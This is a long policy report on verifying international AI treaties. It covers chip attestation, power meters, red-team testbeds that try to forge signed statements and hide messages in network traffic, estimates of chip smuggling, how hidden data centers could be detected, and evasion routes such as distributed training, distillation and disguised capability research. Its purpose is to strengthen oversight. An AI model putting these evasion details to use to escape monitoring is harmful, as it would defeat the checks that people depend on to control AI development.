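Some chips can already run a program in an encrypted area that even the machine's owner can't read, and produce a signed statement identifying the program and the model. This is called confidential computing, and it is the most direct way to show that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. But both sides have to trust the chip. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips would not withstand a well-funded state, and Cankaya doubts that China would trust an American chipmaker to resist the US government. There is also no known way to prove that an advanced chip left the factory without a hidden flaw.

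Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the mechanisms that Aarne and Petrie modeled, put a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. This processor could count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the ledger, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. A sealed case would erase the processor's keys or disable the chip if anyone opened it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Cankaya doubts that any case will withstand tampering by a state whose abilities nobody fully knows, and prefers guards and simple devices that each side builds for itself.

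### Where the surveys agree

Three surveys are designed around difficult conditions. Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) assume the cheater is a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues (2025) want methods that work against states determined to hide violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics.

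Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to very soon, though most of the methods they examined need years of development. Their workaround is for governments to let inspectors into their data centers, so that monitors can do without much of that technology. A Lawfare article that builds on the Oxford findings calls verification possible but not trivial.

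Baker and colleagues rely more on redundancy. They describe six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying. Each could in theory verify an agreement alone, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the first three layers, which are technical, until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

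The clearest disagreement is about power meters. Scher and Thiergart thought that recognizing a job from its power use would probably be difficult against a state, but feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Baker and colleagues made sensors one of their six verification layers, combined with recomputation. The 2026 experiments support Scher and Thiergart on measuring the quantity of computation, for which a power meter alone is nearly useless. The experiments were more successful at recognizing training than Scher and Thiergart expected, at least with single chips and in simulation.

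The surveys also differ on how much hardware would need replacing. Scher and Thiergart emphasize hardware-enabled guarantees that fit existing chips. Baker and colleagues agree that some devices could be added to existing machines, but say that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip and that insecure chips may need replacing. Cankaya, writing later, sets a stricter standard than either, saying that the equipment should take weeks or months to deploy, use parts already on sale, and cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

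### Building and attacking a complete system

A method that works in one experiment may fail when it is connected to real machines and paid experts try to break it. Two companies are testing whether this happens. One of them, Amodo, is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Amodo describes the equipment but reports no error rates or costs for the whole system.

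Lucid Computing, a startup, describes a more adversarial project in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute, which will keep using them for ordinary work. The system must determine where the chips are, whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute runs the team that attacks the system and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The attackers will try to fake power readings, forge the chips' signed statements, hide messages in network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Before testing begins, both sides agree on how to publish the results, including failures.

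One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. That would be good engineering, but on 100,000 H200s, an unexplained 10 percent of a year's work is 88 million chip-hours, enough for six forbidden training runs at top speed, so the ledger would need support from the other instruments.

Lucid also relays Amodo's progress report on the parts of a recomputation system. The algorithms have advanced significantly, but other parts are "not on track": the security of the recomputation servers, the procedures for reporting results, the assurance that taps are correctly in place, and physical security and audits. Test attacks on recomputation systems had not begun, and Lucid wants to put the main components through them within 18 months. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier data center, that scaling to 100,000 is an unsolved problem, and that its equipment can't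 show what happens on undeclared computers.

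## Finding computing that has not been declared

Instruments in a declared data center can't detect forbidden work done elsewhere. If inspectors can't tell what the chips at a known site are doing, they can cut the power as a last resort, but that option doesn't exist for a site nobody has found. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls, because smaller sites leave fewer traces. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus mostly on chips that inspectors already know about.

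### Following chips from the factory

Most authors would start with the chips rather than search a country for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centers to be hard to spot, and think better distributed training will let many small sites do the work of a large one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would restrict, and few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

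If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to its data center, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace most of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites.

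Governments should do better than Epoch because they can demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, write that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. That estimate is therefore not absurd, but it is well above the 78 percent that Epoch has traced even to an owner. If it is right, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips would still be missing, enough to fill three very large data centers.

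Access to the records would be uneven. American officials can ask Nvidia who its customers are, but they would need inspectors in SMIC's factories to count the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei in China. Each month of delay also adds more chips to account for, because new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Chip smuggling into China is the best evidence of how well chip tracking works when someone tries to evade it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a unit researchers commonly use, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI computing in China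 and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch combined two estimates. The first starts from known cases. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. The known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then assumed that investigators notice about a quarter of diverted chips, which gave an estimate of 530,000. The second estimate, 700,000, is the number of sellers in China multiplied by how much each one sells.

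The two results are close, but both combine limited evidence with guesses. Epoch based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers any rate from 10 to 80 percent possible.

Customs records give a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference bought the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. The discrepancy is also visible only because China published its import figures, which it doesn't have to do.

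ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing to estimate China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion piece estimates how much computing Chinese AI work requires and reaches 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk concedes that this method involves much more guessing.

Smuggled chips are mostly hidden from Washington rather than Beijing, since selling them is legal in China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. If Beijing joined an agreement and declared its chips honestly, most of the smuggled ones would appear on the list. But Washington would struggle to check that list. Epoch's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so China could leave out several hundred thousand and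 still submit a plausible declaration.

### Location checks and American law

Smuggling would be easier to detect if chips could prove their location by responding to timed signals from a server. Light travels 150 kilometers and back in one millisecond, so a response within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A response that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip had not been moved to China.

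When a chip doesn't respond, its owner may have smuggled it, unplugged it or thrown it away because it broke. If 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips failed each year, honest owners would report about 200,000 broken chips a year, and inspectors would need to see them to check that they hadn't been smuggled.

American law on verifying the location of chips is unsettled. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of becoming law. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Meanwhile, officials rely on the older method of placing tracking devices in some server shipments, and buyers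 in China already look for them, according to a Reuters report relayed in BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. The agency that enforces the export rules is also short of money. CNAS estimated that the profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the agency's annual enforcement budget.

A location check can't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and Epoch leaves these out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed the practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that since November 19, 2026, a new rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, data centers will have to know who their customers are, and ChinaTalk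 argued that the US government needs this information. But the rule could increase the number of hidden chips. Epoch attributes part of the rise in smuggling to tighter export controls, and a company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to buy smuggled ones.

### What a building gives away

When chips are missing from the records, investigators have to look for where they are running. An H100 draws 700 watts. With servers, networking and cooling, a site with 100,000 of them needs about 130 to 150 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes or more. Some aluminum smelters and desalination plants need similar amounts, and their power lines are visible even in public satellite images, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity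 of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each, so the H100 site would need nearly twice as much power as the average mine.

Smaller clusters need proportionally less power but take longer to finish a forbidden training run. The times below are for 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, with the chips achieving 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100 chips | Power (megawatts) | Time for 10^26 operations | What shows from outside |
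|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130–150 | 15 days | Large cooling plant, heat, major power lines |
| 10,000 | 13–15 | 5 months | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1.3–1.5 | 4 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.13–0.15 | 40 years | Nothing distinctive |

About 4,000 H100s, drawing roughly 6 megawatts, could finish such a run in a year. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set training limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Reaching the highest limit in a year would take about 40,000 H100s and up to 60 megawatts, while reaching the lowest would take 40 H100s and about as much power as 50 homes use. A stricter limit may be safer, but outsiders would be much less likely to notice a breach.

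More efficient chips lower these figures. By Epoch's measure, Nvidia's B200 does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100 and draws about 1,000 watts. About 40,000 B200s could therefore replace 100,000 H100s, and with the same overheads the site would need 74 to 86 megawatts. But a secret project benefits only if it can get new chips. If inspectors control everything that leaves the factories, the hidden stock will need as much power as it did when the agreement began.

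Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling explains much of the difference, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Just 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them is unusual beside a hall for 10,000 H100s, which covers only about 2,000 square meters.

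Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). One recent commercial satellite can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution, day and night, compared with 100 meters for the older Landsat-8. An infrared image shows that a building is using a lot of energy but not what for, so analysts would compare it with other records, such as public lists of data centers. These lists vary in completeness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

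Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. Some 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much electricity.

Utility records can help because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand, and the suspected government may control the utilities that hold the records. National totals are too coarse to reveal a single site, since a 150-megawatt data center uses 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, or about 0.013 percent of China's consumption.

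A large cluster also needs equipment that few other buyers want in such quantities. One reference design for 8,192 chips includes 292 network switches, so at the same ratio 100,000 chips would need about 3,600. Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs officers watch for surges in such components, and that banks report unusual purchases as they already do for suspected money laundering. These clues are weaker than chip records because many more companies make cooling and network equipment than make the chips, and because a small site's orders look routine.

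### Data centers under the sea

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined one possible hiding place in unusual detail. They considered whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could do a large training run on the seabed, then calculated what each kind of sensor would detect. Existing underwater projects are much smaller. The module Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kilowatts, and this cluster would need more than 600 times as much.

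Power and cooling were manageable, but repairs were a severe problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Many common faults need a technician to clean or reconnect a cable.

Heat was a weak signal. The cluster could warm the surface of a calm lake by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees Celsius, enough to stand out from natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, but the warming probably wouldn't stand out in most open coastal water. Scientists have used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometers, but that plant is about 40 times as powerful as the cluster and releases its water at the surface.

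Sound was slightly better. Electrical transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The device would usually have to be inside another country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from shore. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so monitors would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm the source. An agreement would have to explicitly allow both devices.

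The strongest signals come from construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Analysts can follow the ships by satellite and radar, and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure hulls. They would miss work finished before they started watching, though regular repair visits would probably still attract attention.

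Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians can reach the machines there, and construction is much less conspicuous than a fleet of specialized ships. A land site may be easier to detect once it is running, but they think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea outweighs this. Doing the same calculations for land sites would be even more useful, because they see the greater risk there.

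### People who know

Any secret project needs people, and some of them may reveal it. According to Baker and colleagues, how well a whistleblower program works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The usefulness of interviews depends on whether staff can lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's consent, but a third country has trouble checking what they report.

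Financial rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. CNAS proposes a similar incentive for reporting chip smuggling. Such rewards work less well in a country that could imprison the informant. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular face-to-face interviews, so that employees don't have to find a way to reach the inspectors.

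Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons program, is a discouraging baseline for how often insiders talk. It had 30,000 or so employees and produced one senior defector in more than 14 years, or about one per 440,000 person-years. At this rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would produce one every 440 years. Gan's threshold requires a finding about every 31 months, so the project's staff would have to be roughly 170 times as likely to talk as Biopreparat's. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because Biopreparat was smaller in its early years and Soviet scientists could rarely travel. AI researchers change employers often, and many have friends at rival companies. However, a government could restrict their movements, and a smaller project would have fewer people who might talk.

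A cheat might spread the work over many sites to make each less visible, but more people would then have to keep the secret. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judges it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay hidden. MIRI is promoting its own international agreement, and its confidence is hard to reconcile with how quickly physical detection weakens below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

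### How soon anyone would notice

A new site for 100,000 H100s should usually be detectable within Gan's response window, which is 12 months at the start of a pause and about seven months when the agreement fails. Even fast builders need months to construct one, so satellites could photograph it repeatedly before training started. A site already running when the agreement began would be harder to notice, because there would be no construction to photograph and it might look like other heavy industry.

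A cluster of 4,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations within those 12 months while staying below the size that satellites reliably find. Detection would then depend on chip records and people, both of which have been slow. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million in servers reaching China in April and May 2025. The public learned of the charges the following March, although officials had put some shipments on hold earlier. Iraq's hidden nuclear program lasted about a decade. Epoch's central guess is that investigators eventually notice a quarter of chip smuggling, while deterrence in Gan's example requires a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout within the window.

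The comparison looks much better if the hidden stock is too small to matter quickly. If a project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need at least a decade to win, as Plan A estimates, Gan's formula requires only one finding every 26 years. A project with 1,000 staff would meet that if they were about 17 times as likely to talk as Biopreparat's staff, which seems plausible for people who can change jobs and countries. Most of the benefit comes from accounting for chips before the agreement starts, since that determines how many a secret project has. That benefit lasts only as long as 1.5 percent of the world's chips is too few to build a dangerous model.

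## Progress that a limit on computing would miss

A hidden stock of chips that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be enough later, because the amount of computing such a model needs is falling. Even if inspectors found every chip and froze the total, developers could still improve their training methods, pool small sites that nobody monitors, copy stronger models by training on their answers, and hand the research over to AI systems.

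A freeze on training compute would still slow progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year. If the algorithmic factor is three, developers' effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year, and a freeze would reduce that to threefold. Capability tends to follow the logarithm of effective compute, so it would improve at about 40 percent of its former pace.

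### A cluster that keeps shrinking

Researchers estimate efficiency gains by comparing how much compute models released years apart needed to reach the same score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one such estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that such estimates leave out much of the progress in reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and it warns that this guess could change from one day to the next.

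About 4,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a year. The table shows how many could train an equally capable model in a year as methods improve, assuming the hidden project learns of the improvements.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 4,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 360 |
| 3 times | 4,000 | 1,330 | 440 | 150 |
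| 10 times | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 4 |

In the middle row, the site needs about 6 megawatts today. After three years it needs about 0.2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary businesses use. To keep prohibiting the same capability, governments would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^24 operations over those three years. With each reduction, inspectors would have to cover more sites, including smaller ones.

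The rate in the bottom row is probably too fast for a small hidden project, because many improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but perhaps only a 20-fold gain for tiny runs of 10^16 operations. The top row uses the paper's rate for runs of 10^23 operations, as Epoch AI calculates it. A freeze would also slow frontier developers, since they could no longer try new methods in ever larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has grown much.

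The 2.2 figure leaves out better training data, which may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, though Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less. A dataset is also easy to move to a hidden site. Developers can use existing models to write new training data, and a monitor who checks only that chips are doing inference would not detect this.

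A factor of three seems a reasonable middle estimate. But the uncertainty complicates drafting a treaty, because after three years the same threshold could correspond to a small data center or half of one server.

### What OpenAI's pretraining record shows

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these losses for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

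This doesn't mean training became seven times as efficient. Over a modest range, each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by about the same amount, so if the old slope represented a threefold gain each year, the new one would represent a gain of more than 2,000-fold, which is hard to believe. The old slope was probably unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once.

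The cause of the drop matters for a fixed threshold because a compute limit would have stopped only the part that came from larger runs, not the part that came from better methods. A curve of loss against release date can't separate the two, but it does show that progress can be very uneven. A government that set a threshold in January 2026 using the previous three years' trend could have been badly wrong within months. More jumps may be coming, since OpenAI's chief scientist expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

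Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A treaty could count the operations used for reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but monitors could easily mistake them for inference.

### Many small sites

Limits on bandwidth stop a large training run only if the chips have to exchange adjustments in every round. Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of rounds before the sites combine their results. For a trillion-parameter model, one exchange of 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is tolerable once every 500 rounds but would make training impractical if it happened every round.

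The startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents in 2024, and in 2025 it used a distributed network for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The first run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so distributed training is still far from the frontier. Reinforcement learning suits distributed sites because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and each site only has to send back the text.

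As the computing needed to train a given model shrinks, evading a limit through distributed training takes fewer sites. If a treaty let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, a cheater would need 250 such sites to do a run of 10^26 operations in a year. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, ten sites would be enough for an equally capable model after three years. Memory would be an obstacle, since 16 H100s can hold only about 80 billion parameters during ordinary training, and splitting a larger model between sites requires much faster connections. MIRI is confident that a distributed operation would be discovered, but this is more plausible for 250 sites than for ten, which a handful of people could run.

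### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student needs much less compute because it doesn't have to discover everything the teacher learned. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. DistilBERT is too small to show whether the same ratio would hold for a frontier model, but if it did, a cheat could copy the model produced by a 10^26 run in a year with 120 H100s. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which the cheat wouldn't have to supply.

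A student model usually ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher, so distillation helps followers more than leaders. It could still undermine a pause by shortening the time available to respond, because followers can copy the leader's best model if it stays on sale during the pause. The seller is best placed to detect copying because it can see every request. But a buyer can use many accounts, and a large set of varied questions may look like a busy customer's normal traffic.

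### AI systems doing the research

Automating AI research requires the ability to write and run experiments and the ability to decide which ones are worth running. Evidence that models have the first ability is strong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a long-running Anthropic experiment in which the company's models are now significantly better at speeding up model training than people given a fixed amount of time.

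The second ability is harder to measure. IFP cites an open-ended safety research project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

Sources disagree about whether all this has made AI progress itself faster. IFP notes that Anthropic's measurements showed a speedup while Epoch AI's, as of August, did not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that benchmark trends suggest AI can complete with the length that companies have measured on their own work, where length is the time a human would need. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark trends suggest tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as those Google measured. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, thinks Anthropic's acceleration in late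 2025 may simply be the effect of training models to reason, which had sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*).

Outsiders can't settle this because companies hold the evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, how that compares with labor costs, and how many experiments they run. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. This is an example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the facts a rival would need to judge Anthropic's pace could also help it catch up.

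### A treaty that restricts research

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit both compute and research. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

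These numbers are fairly consistent at the upper limit, since 16 H100s running at top speed for a year would perform almost exactly 10^24 operations. The lower limit is easier to evade. At 40 percent of top speed, the same 16 chips would pass 10^22 operations in about nine days, so anyone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could secretly do a run that needed approval.

The draft gives three reasons for restricting research as well as computing. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, any verification system that isn't draconian would last only a few years before ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Sudden advances could give much less warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of normal progress. Developers might also find an entirely different approach that needs far less compute.

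Governments would check the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They would also inspect the permitted medium-sized training runs to confirm that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Monitoring chips could therefore help expose banned research, but only if the violator uses the discovery at a monitored site.

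The draft's authors acknowledge that they are "not excited" about restricting research, and that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI even if they hardly affect other fields. The halt could last decades. It would exempt self-driving cars and other narrow uses, and people could keep using existing models, but a government could quickly turn the chips left in place to forbidden work. If the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, a breakout might take a decade or more, but the authors chose not to propose this because they wanted to preserve the economic value of today's AI.

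Their plan also has a time limit. They write that if developers had already trained a model that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. They thought in 2025 that the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. METR's findings a year later suggest that time for this option may be running out, although Naam's comparison is a reason to doubt that it has run out already.

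### Limiting what companies do with new models

Amodei's speed limit directly addresses how models are used. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, the company won't use a model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after it finishes training, as quoted by Häggström. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

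In his criticism, Häggström assumes that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

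Verifying the wait requires knowing when training finished, whether the model counts as an advance, and what each request to it was for. A company could use a nearly finished version for research and declare training complete later. It could also describe capability research as product or safety work, which often overlaps with it. An assessor inside the company with access to the logs could catch crude evasion that a satellite or power meter would miss.

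OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based partly on loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as an agreement among companies to stay below each limit until they pass a set test of how well they can explain what their models do and catch bad behavior. These tests would serve as safety milestones. This would require progress on safety as well as restraint. In Gan's model, verified safety research makes an agreement last longer, which is a reason to want both.

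A loss limit also avoids the shrinking-threshold problem in pretraining, because a better algorithm lowers the loss. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica relays the argument that companies under a pretraining limit would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Mowshowitz adds that losses are hard to compare between companies that use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Inspectors can also measure the loss of only those models that a company hands over. The safety milestones might be even harder to judge, since there is no agreed scale for how well a company understands its model.

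IFP proposes an if-then rule for pacing AI. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and at what level, though IFP doesn't supply these thresholds itself. If a company crossed one, governments would encourage it to move chips and staff toward spreading existing AI or making further research safer. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today, so IFP asks for far less restraint than MIRI does.

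Six of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification technology. They include hardware testbeds, prize competitions, a fully verifiable data center and better intelligence on other countries' computing. These would help show where chips are and what they run. Two of the less technical recommendations may matter more for detecting dangerous research. Companies would publish information about how far they have automated their research, and Congress would protect whistleblowers.

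### What inspectors could observe

| Source of progress | Visible from outside | Visible with access | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Published papers | Code, datasets and methods in monitored runs | Ideas tested on a few chips |
| Training over small sites | Chip purchases, perhaps network traffic | Jobs and connections at each site | Sites below the reporting limit |
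| Distillation | Very little | Requests and accounts at the company being copied | Purchases spread over many accounts |
| Automated research | The pace of public releases | Agents' logs, spending and experiments | Approved models doing disguised work |

Of the four, distributed training is closest to an ordinary chip-counting problem. Checking for the others depends on access inside companies and on people willing to talk. Network controls can't stop a researcher from leaving a company with a new method in her head.

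Automating research could make some of this progress easier to monitor. A human researcher's reasoning leaves few records, but an AI agent's instructions, code and results can be logged. If agents take over most research at a declared data center, inspectors may get a better record of it than they had of human work. These logs would not cover agents running at a hidden site.

### Whether research limits require too much surveillance

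Enforcing a ban on ideas could mean reading scientists' messages, questioning them about their colleagues, and searching their computers for forbidden experiments. Governments could turn the same powers on journalists or political opponents. One of IFP's criteria for near-term policy is to avoid any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and an agency that polices AI research would have trouble meeting it.

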